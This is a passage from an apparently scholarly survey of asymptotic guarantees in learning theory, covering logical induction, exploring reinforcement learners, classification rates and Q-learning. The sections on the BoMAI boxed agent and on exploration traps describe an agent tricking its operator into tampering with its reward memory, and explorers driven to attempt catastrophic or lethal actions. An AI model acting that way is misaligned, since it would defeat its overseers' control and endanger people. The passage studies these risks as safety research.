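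The critics accept that limit results can be encouraging in fields where good finite results tend to follow, since a slow algorithm for a problem is often a first step towards a fast one. They doubt that this applies to logical induction, because Proposition 5.5.1 rules out a general deadline even in principle. The results about timely learning were meant to show that prices are meaningful before they approach their limits, but those results also hold only "eventually".

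Defenders reply that much of complexity theory and statistics consists of asymptotic results. They credit the paper with proving that a reasoner with these limit properties can exist, which was far from obvious, and say stronger results can build on it. They also argue that requiring a single deadline for all traders would be unreasonable. A programmer can write any true sentence into a trader. Every day some true sentences are very cheap, and a trader that happens to contain one priced at a cent can multiply its money a hundredfold. No reasoner with limited time can prevent this, so a trader's success does not always mean that the reasoner reasoned badly.

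The defenders' most specific reply is that LIA satisfies a finite bound, which one can work out from its construction. The firm's total winnings never exceed $1. The firm includes a version of trader k that can't lose more than b dollars, and scales its trades down by a factor of 2 to the power k + b. All the other traders in the firm can lose at most $2 between them. If this version of trader k has won w dollars, the firm therefore has at least w/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2 dollars. Since the firm never has more than $1,

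w ≤ 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

With a budget of $1, the tenth trader on the list can never win more than $6,144. Suppose this trader watches a sequence of theorems, buys one share when the current sentence costs less than 90 cents, waits for the proof, and then starts again. Each completed round earns at least 10 cents, so there can be at most 61,440 rounds. (The smoothing that makes the trader continuous changes these figures slightly.)

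This resembles a mistake bound, which fixes in advance a cap on the total number of errors. Like any mistake bound, it doesn't limit the time to convergence. While the trader waits for a proof, which may take until day 2ⁿ, LIA can misprice many more sentences that the trader doesn't bet on.

The day-23 example shows that the cap comes from the algorithm and does not follow from the criterion. Suppose the tenth trader makes only one trade, buying a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" on day 23. With a budget of $1, it can win at most $6,144 against LIA's prices. If someone sets all of that day's prices to zero, the trader pays nothing and wins a million dollars once the sentence is published. The ruined market breaks the cap but is still a logical inductor.

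Even for LIA, the cap on a trader's winnings depends on the trader's place in the list, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order open. If the list starts with a million traders that never trade, the firm makes no trades for the first million days. Because LIA gives nonzero prices only to sentences in which the firm might trade, every price is zero throughout that period. The former tenth trader is now number 1,000,010, and the cap on its winnings has about 301,000 digits. LIA can therefore produce a bad prefix without anyone tampering with its prices.

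Defenders would order the traders by the length of their programs, so that LIA learns simple patterns first. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses, has the same preference for simplicity and favours the shorter ones. The critics agree that a good order might lead to a good algorithm, but they would credit the order for its success. Theorem 4.6.1 proves the critics right about the criterion itself. The defenders have shown that a particular algorithm can have a finite guarantee, whose strength depends on the order of the traders, which the criterion doesn't specify.

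Related predictors also have cumulative bounds. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a predictor of binary sequences that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The paper compares this predictor with a model that respects given lower and upper limits on the probability of the next digit. The predictor's total expected extra error over an infinite run is at most a constant, so its excess errors must die out, but the constant doesn't determine when.

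### From beliefs to decisions

Logical inductors only assign probabilities, but bounded rational inductive agents apply a similar idea to choices. Each agent faces an endless series of decision problems, which may include bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. For each problem, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Hypotheses take the place of traders. Each is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

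The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and the total amount by which actual rewards fall short of promised rewards in those tests must grow without limit. An agent that meets both conditions learns, for example, to value a lottery at its expected reward.

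If early choices don't affect later problems, an agent that meets both conditions still meets them when its first N rounds are ruined. With rewards and estimates between 0 and 1, those rounds change the total of the agent's overestimates by at most 2N, and the effect on the long-run average shrinks to zero. The ruined rounds may also spoil up to N tests of a hypothesis, but a shortfall that would have grown without limit still does so.

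When early choices do affect later problems, the ruined rounds may trap the agent. In a repeated game, for example, an opponent might cooperate until the agent first betrays it and then punish the agent in every later round. An agent that betrays the opponent at the start can still switch to a method that meets the two conditions on the remaining rounds, and it then meets them for the whole game. Hypotheses that predict the rewards of cooperation now fail their tests, so the agent correctly rejects them. The agent counts as rational by this definition, although it will be punished for the rest of the game.

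## Reinforcement learners that are optimal only eventually

A reinforcement learner, unlike a logical inductor, can do lasting damage to its world while it learns. To be asymptotically optimal across a broad class of environments, it has to take risks to learn and keep taking them. Under one further assumption about the world, such an agent is certain to eventually be destroyed or disabled.

### Which agents can be optimal in the limit

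Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality in every deterministic computable environment, or even the weak version, which requires only that the value gap averaged over time converge to zero.

Their proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal starts from a world with two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives none. With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 "down" actions lowers the agent's value to less than ⅜ when ½ is attainable, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making runs that long after some step T. A second world is identical except that, after T, the 29th consecutive "down" and every "down" that follows give a reward of 1. The agent never reaches the 29th, so it can't tell the two worlds apart. In the second world it gets a reward of at most ½ at every step, while a policy of constant "down" would have a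 value of about ¾.

A randomised agent can avoid this problem because it can explore more and more rarely without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps, and the total still grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues used this in their strongly optimal agent, Inq. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. The proof also requires that the agent not become increasingly farsighted over time.

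Weak optimality is easier to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that works from a numbered list of the environments in the class and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step n it also starts, with probability 1/n, a burst of about log n coin-flip actions. New evidence can only move the agent down the list, and never past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one entry. If that entry is wrong in a way that repeatedly loses reward, some finite sequence of actions would expose the mistake. The random bursts give the agent endless chances to take that sequence, and with probability 1 it eventually does.

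The wait can be extremely long. With γ = 0.99, a mistake that takes 459 particular actions in a row to expose can still reduce the agent's value by 1%. No single burst is that long until about step 10¹⁹⁹ (using natural logarithms), and even then it has only about a 1 in 10¹³⁸ chance of getting every action right.

No computer could run this agent, and Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy that a computer can run is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, some world runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy never receives any reward there.

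An agent can also look too far ahead. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at every step t the next t steps carry half of the remaining weight, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. To rule out a prize hidden behind t unrewarding steps, it would have to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it has already been running. Under this discounting, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour, and they expect even a formal definition that covers it to be hard to find.

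### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of their own guarantee with an agent that destroys itself on its first step and gets no reward afterwards, whatever it does. No policy could do better from step 2 onwards, so its value gap is zero. To meet the guarantee across the whole class, the agent must also do well in worlds where the same action is harmless. It can do this by following Inq from step 2 onwards, which makes it an example of the earlier splice with N = 1.

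Vanishing average regret would disqualify this agent, but no agent can guarantee it over a class that contains both of these worlds:

- In world A, going left at step 1 brings a reward of 1 at every step, and going right brings a reward of 0 at every step.
- In world B, going right brings the 1s and going left brings the 0s.

Later actions have no effect, and the agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it makes its first choice. Suppose it goes left with probability p. After T steps its expected regret is

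(1 − p)T in world A, and pT in world B.

The agent's expected regrets in the two worlds after T steps add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. After a million steps, an agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of half a million in each world. An agent that always goes left has a regret of zero in A and a million in B. However long it runs, every agent has an average expected regret of at least ½ per step in one of the two worlds. The agent learns which world it is in from the first reward, but by then it can't use the information.

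Both worlds are simple programs, so the class of all computable environments contains them. Theorists who want a guarantee over that class therefore measure the value gap from the present history. In worlds A and B, every agent then has a value gap of zero from step 2 onwards, even one that chose wrongly. The theorem can be proved because this measure excludes the loss from the wrong choice.

### How the guarantee leads into traps

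An agent that has fallen into a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that requiring asymptotic optimality also leads agents into traps.

Their main assumption, No Heaven, is that whatever the agent does in the true world, its value does not approach 1, the value of receiving maximum reward for ever. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a red button in such a world. It presses the button three times, gains nothing, and never presses it again. Suppose also that a "heaven" world is identical to the real one until the fourth press, which brings the maximum reward at every step from then on. Since the agent never makes a fourth press, it has the same experience in both worlds. But in the heaven world the best attainable value is 1 whenever the agent stands in front of the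 button, and the agent's own value stays below that by some fixed margin, so the agent is not strongly optimal there. A strongly optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often, however many times it has gained nothing.

The argument works for any computable plan of any fixed length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Some of those plans may be dangerous. If one of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent survives 10,000 attempts with probability about 1 in 22,000, and infinitely many with probability zero.

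The theorem applies to any event, including harm to people. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops having recurring opportunities to bring it about with any fixed probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, which covers only opportunities that keep arising in a lasting fraction of the agent's steps. In an online discussion of another agent, under his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that an explorer driven by curiosity has to try killing everyone in case that turns out to be a "weird cheat code".

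This is also a limit theorem, and it doesn't specify when the disaster would happen. It also depends on the breadth of the class. An agent that rules out heaven worlds in advance doesn't need to press the button again, but its guarantee then doesn't cover those worlds. The No Heaven Assumption matters less in practice, because the best-known asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp, try everything even where the assumption fails. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough.

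Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested approximations of these three agents in ten-by-ten grids. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, where an agent would lose 30 points per step forever. Averaging over 20 runs, they report that the agents explored until they fell into the traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor scored higher than any of them.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump to find out.

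### Bayes-optimal agents and bad priors

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the risk of an experiment against its likely benefit, so it can decide against it. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent, was still weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) by showing that such agents can stop exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* includes a small example of how this happens. A safe action always gives a reward of ½, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to that step never coming and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with more weight on early ones. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, testing the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing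 it. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward forever. According to the paper, stopping seems reasonable given what exploration does to asymptotically optimal agents.

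How reasonably the agent behaves depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. They start with an ordinary universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment, and choose any computable policy π. They then add a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. In the combined prior, hell has probability 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary prior has the remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε). The combined prior is still universal, because it gives some probability to every computable environment.

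While the agent obeys π, the two parts make the same predictions, so no observation can shift probability from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. It therefore values any other action at less than 0.01, and it obeys π as long as it expects π to earn more than that. Suppose π earns 2% of the maximum reward at every step, while some other action would earn all of it. The agent soon predicts π's reward accurately, but if ε is small enough, it never learns that the other action would earn more.

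This failure can last for ever, not just for a finite beginning. The same construction also shows that Bayes-optimality does little to restrict behaviour over a finite beginning. For any computable policy and any number of steps, Leike and Hutter can choose ε so that the Bayes-optimal agent must follow the policy for at least that many steps, whatever the environment does. Knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior therefore doesn't rule out a million harmful steps at the start.

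Pure prediction is less sensitive to the prior. When Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence of digits, changing the universal prior changes the number of errors only by a constant, because the predictor can check each forecast against the next digit. AIXI cannot check its beliefs about actions it never takes, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

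They suggest extra exploration as a remedy, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it, with Thompson sampling as the example. But exploration brings back the problem of traps, because in some computable world any departure from π leads to permanent punishment. The dogmatic agent is right to follow π in that world, while Inq explores and is punished forever.

### An agent that becomes safe in the limit

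Researchers have also proved a limit guarantee about safety. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, its rewards for that episode are already final, so it gains nothing by seeking power outside the room.

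But the agent has to learn this. Each episode, it plans with whichever model of the world it considers most probable. In one possible model, the reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this model predicts as well as the true one. An agent that planned with this model might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory.

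Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode bring about. To favour benign models, they multiply a model's prior probability by a factor β, below 1, for each unit of memory it needs to simulate an episode. They assume that a dangerous model that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one, because it has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. On this assumption, and if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, they prove that

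as β → 0, the probability that there is an episode i₀ after which every model the agent uses is benign tends to 1.

A separate proof shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes so the agent can learn.

The safety theorem puts no bound on i₀ and doesn't cover the episodes before it, any one of which could be disastrous. Cohen's original term for the agent was "asymptotically benign". He suspects that it is safe for its whole lifetime, but he kept "asymptotically" in the title because that was all he had proved. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only an informal argument about the early episodes, which is that a probability close to 1 of eventual safety doesn't come about by accident, and this suggests that the whole design works towards safety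 from the start.

An early draft of the proposal is a counterexample to this reasoning. It penalised running time instead of memory, multiplying a model's prior probability by a factor β for every step of computation. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined this version and estimated that the true model needs at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode, since it has to simulate a human. Even with β = 0.999, that lowers its prior probability by a factor of about e to the power 10¹². A rival model could avoid nearly all of this penalty by working out its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table, because the prior didn't penalise computation done in advance. The rival has to specify N, but very short programs can describe very large numbers. The true model is favoured only when every N large enough to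 cover the episodes so far takes about 10¹² bits to describe, and until then the penalty that was supposed to make the agent safe has no effect. The number of episodes this requires comes from the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.

Cohen conceded the point and replaced the prior. The limit theorem already held for the flawed version.

Cohen also considered letting the mentor act for the first E episodes, so that the agent would take control only once it was safe. In the version under discussion, i₀ was the later of two dates. By the first, the agent has rejected the simplest models that involve tampering with memory, which happens while the mentor is still acting if E is large enough. By the second, the agent's model accurately predicts the results of its own behaviour. A larger E only postpones the second date, because the agent has to act before it can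 learn what its actions do. Cohen could not think of a plausible model that would be dangerous between the two dates, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory problem.

Christiano also argued that asymptotic safety is easier to prove than it looks, if one assumes that nothing irreversible goes wrong at any finite time. A dangerous model loses credibility whenever it leads to a prediction that differs from the true model's. This can happen only finitely often, so i₀ can be any episode after the last such difference. An agent that learned purely by making dangerous mistakes would therefore satisfy the same theorem. Cohen replied that his proof instead shows that the agent comes to reject dangerous plans without ever trying them. That is a point in favour of the design, but it appears only in the proof, not in the theorem.

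Christiano's broader objection is that anyone who analyses safety in the limit should also analyse competitiveness (usefulness per unit of computation) in the same limit. An algorithm might become safe only because it eventually becomes too slow to be useful, and its behaviour in the limit would then be a poor guide to any version people would want to run. He pointed out that BoMAI plans by comparing every possible sequence of actions in an episode, and that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the episode's length.

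Cohen accepted the principle but denied that his agent's safety depends on such a slowdown. Practical versions would replace the exhaustive search with something faster. He also expects the agent to start with cheap, rough models of the world, and to far surpass human performance long before those models are accurate. If he is right, the agent is more competitive than Christiano feared, but the missing bound on i₀ matters more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually matches its mentor and probably becomes benign, but they don't prove which happens first. An agent that surpassed humans long before it became benign could do great harm in the meantime, and the proofs don't rule this out.

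## Rates: when "eventually" comes with a date

A convergence rate gives a date for "eventually" only if we can calculate every number in it before the learner starts. Many published rates contain constants that depend on the unknown environment. Such a rate describes how the error declines, but it still permits any behaviour over any finite beginning.

Classification is a good setting for comparing rates because a classifier doesn't change the world it learns about. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution, each an input with a label of 0 or 1. It then outputs a rule for labelling further inputs, and its error is the probability that this rule mislabels the next example.

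### Why no classifier has a date for every distribution

In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some versions of the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar examples, approach the lowest achievable error under every distribution as the number of examples grows.

Devroye (1982) proved in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that no method has a convergence rate that holds for every distribution. For any method and any n, there is a distribution under which a perfect rule exists but the method's expected error after n examples is arbitrarily close to 50%.

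To see why, take K numbered boxes and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether it contains a 0 or a 1. Each example reveals the contents of a random box, and the test question also concerns a random box. The chance that none of the n examples revealed that box is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. When this happens, the method has no information about the coin and is wrong half the time. On average over all the ways the coins could fall, its expected error is therefore at least

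½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

For at least one way of filling the boxes, the method's error is at least as high as its average over all the ways. Filling the boxes that way gives an ordinary distribution, for which the list of each box's contents is a perfect rule. With ten billion boxes, the method's error on this distribution after 100 million examples is at least 49.5%.

Here the world causes the delay, as the bad prefix did, and a longer delay needs more boxes. Devroye also proved that for any method and any sequence of numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, a single distribution keeps the method's error above the sequence for infinitely many n. A later version of the theorem gives this for every n, provided the sequence is decreasing and starts at 1/16 or less. The proof uses infinitely many boxes, with probabilities chosen so that the boxes not yet seen always have enough total probability to keep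 the error above the sequence. One suitable sequence is 1/(16(1 + log₁₀ n)), so for every method there is a distribution under which its error is still above 0.1% after 10⁶¹ examples.

Devroye concluded that any theorem about rates has to assume something about the distribution. The assumption has to restrict how labels depend on inputs, because both results still hold when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No finite set of examples can confirm such an assumption, for instance that the dependence is smooth.

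### Rates with constants nobody knows

In the first of these theorems, the bad distribution may change with n. Antos and Lugosi find such bounds unsatisfactory because the bounds don't show how the error falls in one fixed problem as data accumulates. The error might still fall exponentially in every fixed problem, and for some classes it does.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, developed this idea into a general theory. They start from a class of candidate rules and consider every distribution under which some candidate is perfect, or candidates come arbitrarily close to perfect. The class is learnable at rate R if a single method satisfies, for every such distribution and every n,

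expected error after n examples ≤ C·R(cn)

where C and c are positive constants that may depend on the distribution. They call these rates universal, as opposed to uniform rates, whose constants are the same for every distribution. Apart from trivial classes, they proved, the best universal rate is always e⁻ⁿ, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

A threshold rule, for example, labels a number 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise. The best rate is 1/n if inputs and thresholds can be any real numbers, and exponential if they have to be whole numbers. The difference depends on whether a questioner could go on for ever choosing inputs for which both labels are still possible, whatever the earlier answers were. With real numbers the questioner can, because there is always another number between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. With positive whole numbers, the first answer of 1 leaves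 only finitely many possible thresholds. A harder version of this game, in which the questioner asks about ever larger batches of inputs at once, separates the classes with a linear rate from those that can be arbitrarily slow.

Bousquet and colleagues also describe a class with an exponential universal rate and no uniform rate. It can be pictured as a building with k boxes in room k, for every positive whole number k, where every candidate rule puts all its 1s in a single room. A cautious learner can label a box 1 if it has seen a 1 there, and 0 otherwise. It is then wrong only about the finitely many boxes whose 1s it hasn't seen, and the chance of missing any particular one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

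But how fast it shrinks depends on the room. Suppose the examples are drawn evenly from the room with a billion boxes, and every box contains a 1. The cautious learner's expected error is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which is almost the same as e⁻ᶜⁿ with c = 10⁻⁹ and fits the definition with C = 1. The error is 99.9% after a million examples, 37% after a billion, and 1% only after about 4.6 billion. A learner that guesses every box contains a 1 would do better here, but by Devroye's argument, some other way of filling the same boxes would leave it with at least half the cautious learner's error. The building also has a room with a trillion boxes, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

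The constant C permits bad prefixes too. If we change a learner with an exponential rate so that it outputs useless rules until it has seen more than N examples, it still has an exponential rate with the same c, provided C is at least eᶜᴺ. This is because the bound C·e⁻ᶜⁿ is then at least 1 for every n up to N, and no error can exceed 1. The same argument works for a linear rate. So an exponential rate with free constants is a liveness property and, like plain convergence, forbids no finite history.

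Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, removed the assumption that the class contains a perfect candidate. In this "agnostic" setting, the aim is to do as well as the best candidate, and they found four possible rates for the excess error:

- Finite classes keep the rate e⁻ⁿ.
- Infinite classes that had an exponential rate now have a near-exponential one. They can achieve any rate e to the power −ψ(n) in which ψ grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, but not e⁻ⁿ itself.
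- Classes that had a linear rate now have a rate faster than 1/√n. The excess error becomes negligible compared with 1/√n under every distribution.
- The remaining classes are still arbitrarily slow.

In the third case, even the shape of the decline is partly unknown. For any bound that shrinks faster than 1/√n, some distribution violates it whatever the choice of constants.

| Candidate rules | Universal rate with a perfect candidate | Universal rate in the agnostic setting | Uniform rate with a perfect candidate |
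|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ rules | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Whole-number thresholds | e⁻ⁿ | near-exponential | 1/n |
| Rooms of boxes | e⁻ⁿ | near-exponential | none |
| Real-number thresholds | 1/n | faster than 1/√n | 1/n |
| All rules | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | none |

These are the rates of the best learners, and ordinary ones can be much slower. Many practical methods use empirical risk minimisation, which chooses a candidate that makes the fewest errors on the examples. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) analyses the worst learners of this kind. On whole-number thresholds, they achieve a rate of only 1/n. They can be arbitrarily slow in a variant of the building where room i has 2ⁱ boxes and every candidate puts 1s in at least half the boxes of one room. If every box actually contains a 0, a bad minimiser can pick a room where it has seen few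 boxes, predict 1s in all the unseen boxes there, and move to another room when the examples prove it wrong. The cautious learner makes no errors in this case. For the agnostic setting, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds that every class without a uniform rate has some minimiser that is arbitrarily slow on it.

Bousquet and colleagues defend universal rates on practical grounds. In practice, the source of the data is fixed, and people judge a learner by watching its error fall as they add examples. Experiments in the early 1990s showed that error could fall much faster than uniform theory predicted. The unknown constants also matter less if someone can test a classifier before relying on it. By a standard inequality, about 72,500 fresh examples are enough to measure its error to within one percentage point, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of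 failure, whatever the distribution. An agent that learns by acting in the world can't wait to be tested, because its early mistakes have real consequences.

### A bound that holds for every distribution

For a finite class, one short calculation gives both a universal and a uniform rate. Suppose a candidate rule has error ε. The probability that it nevertheless labels n independent examples correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵋⁿ. If there are M candidates, the probability that any candidate with error ε or more fits all the examples is therefore at most

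M·e⁻ᵋⁿ

To get a uniform rate, choose an acceptable chance of failure δ, set this expression equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n

With M = 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, enough for every rule that 100 bits can specify, ln M is 69.3. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of failure adds 13.8. Any learner that outputs a candidate consistent with all n of its examples therefore has an error of at most 83.1/n, except with probability at most one in a million. This holds under every distribution for which the class contains a perfect candidate. About 8,300 examples are enough for 1% error, and about 83,000 for 0.1%. With fewer than 84 examples, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the error.

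The universal rate comes from the same expression, with ε now the smallest nonzero error of any candidate under the actual distribution. The chance that any imperfect candidate survives then falls exponentially with n. But if the smallest nonzero error is one billionth, the expression stays above 1 until about 69 billion examples, whereas the uniform bound already guarantees 1% error after 8,300. In this case the exponential rate describes only the final stage, when the learner eliminates its last tiny errors, and the nominally slower 1/n rate describes all the earlier progress.

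A uniform bound can also conflict with finite evidence. Suppose a consistent learner has seen 10,000 examples and a large test shows its error is 5%. The bound allows only 0.83%, so either a one-in-a-million event has occurred or one of the assumptions is false. No such test could count against a bound whose constants are unknown.

Widening the class requires surprisingly few extra examples in this setting. Each extra bit in the description of a rule adds about 0.69 to the numerator, so 200-bit rules have a bound of 152.4/n. For rules of a billion bits, 1% error takes about 69 billion examples. In infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the number of bits. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, the best uniform rate is proportional to the VC dimension divided by n. If it is infinite, there is no uniform rate, because the class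 can then fill any number of Devroye's boxes in every possible way. In the agnostic setting, the uniform rate slows to 1/√n, so reducing the excess error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many examples.

### Q-learning and the 10¹⁰⁰ updates

Some well-known reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge but do so extremely slowly in certain environments. Nobody designed them to be slow, and researchers discovered the delay when they calculated convergence rates.

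Q-learning keeps an estimate for every action in every state of a Markov decision process. The estimate is of the discounted reward that the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Each time the agent takes the action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state)

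The step size α determines how far each update moves the estimate. In a finite process with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to the true values if every action in every state receives infinitely many updates and α shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly. Setting α to 1/t at the tth update satisfies the condition on α, and is a natural choice because it gives every observation equal weight, as in an ordinary average.

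Consider a state with two actions. "Exit" pays 0.1 and ends the episode, after which the agent starts again in the same state. "Loop" pays nothing and leads straight back to the state. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent has the correct estimate of 0.1 for the exit, but it starts with an estimate of 1 for the loop. As long as the loop's estimate is the higher of the two, it also serves as the "highest estimate in the next state", so each update gives

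new estimate = (1 − 1/t) × old + (1/t) × 0.99 × old = (1 − 0.01/t) × old

The agent uses its overestimate to correct that same overestimate, so update t removes only a fraction 0.01/t of it. These fractions add up to about 0.01 × ln t, so after t updates the estimate is roughly t to the power −0.01. It is still 0.87 after a million updates and 0.76 after a trillion. It falls to 0.1, the value of the exit, after about 10¹⁰⁰ updates.

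Until then, the agent prefers an action that gives no reward, even though the convergence theorem applies to it throughout. If it takes the exit on one step in a hundred to explore, it still wastes the other 99.

*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that this behaviour is general. With a step size of 1/t, the convergence time depends exponentially on 1/(1 − γ), and a simple example proves that better analysis can't remove this dependence. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows that, under its assumptions, the mean squared error after n updates asymptotically falls no faster than 1/n²⁽¹⁻ᵞ⁾. With γ = 0.99, halving the squared error can therefore require a run 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as long.

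The repair is to change the step size. Even-Dar and Mansour proved that if α is 1/tʷ, with w between ½ and 1, the convergence time depends only polynomially on 1/(1 − γ). In the example, w = 0.6 brings the loop's estimate down to 0.1 after about 83,000 updates. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) also obtains polynomial bounds, with the step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t). In the example, update t then multiplies the estimate by

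(1 + 0.01(t − 1))/(1 + 0.01t)

In the product of these factors, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the estimate after t updates is 1/(1 + 0.01t). It reaches 0.1 after 900 updates.

All three step sizes satisfy the conditions of the same convergence theorem, whether convergence takes 900 updates or 10¹⁰⁰. The last repair is possible because the designer chooses γ and can build it into the step size. A step can still be too small for the length of the run. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes a process in which a constant step of at most 1/((1 − γ)T) leaves the average estimate too low by at least 3/(4e²(1 − γ)) after T updates. With γ = 0.99 and a run of a million updates, any constant step up to 0.0001 leaves the average estimate at least 10 too low, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100.

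### Policy gradient with perfect information

Another standard method, softmax policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. It stores a score for each action in each state and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of their scores. It repeatedly moves the scores in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. Researchers first proved that this converges to an optimal policy, without giving a rate. Researchers later proved that the gap after k iterations is at most a constant divided by k. But the constant depends on the lowest probability that the algorithm assigns to the best action during the run, and nobody knows that probability in advance.

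Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can be. They consider discount factors above 0.96, step sizes η below (1 − γ)²/5 and processes with sufficiently many states. For these they construct a process with S states in which the algorithm needs at least

(c₁/η) × Sᴱ iterations, where E = 2 to the power c₂/(1 − γ),

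before its average shortfall in value is down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The number of iterations is a power of the number of states, and the exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

The delay in this result occurs under favourable conditions. The algorithm has a complete model of the environment and calculates each gradient exactly, so neither missing information nor chance causes the delay. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and gives every starting state equal weight, and no state has more than three actions. With these step sizes, the value of its policy also never falls from one iteration to the next.

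The slow convergence comes from a chain of states in which the best action at one state pays off only after the policy has improved at others. Until then, the best action looks worse than the alternatives, so the algorithm makes it less likely, and a longer wait makes it rarer still. The gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability, so an action that has become rare recovers slowly. In the construction, each state's convergence time is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 iterations, the state twenty places later takes at least about 10¹⁷³ iterations.

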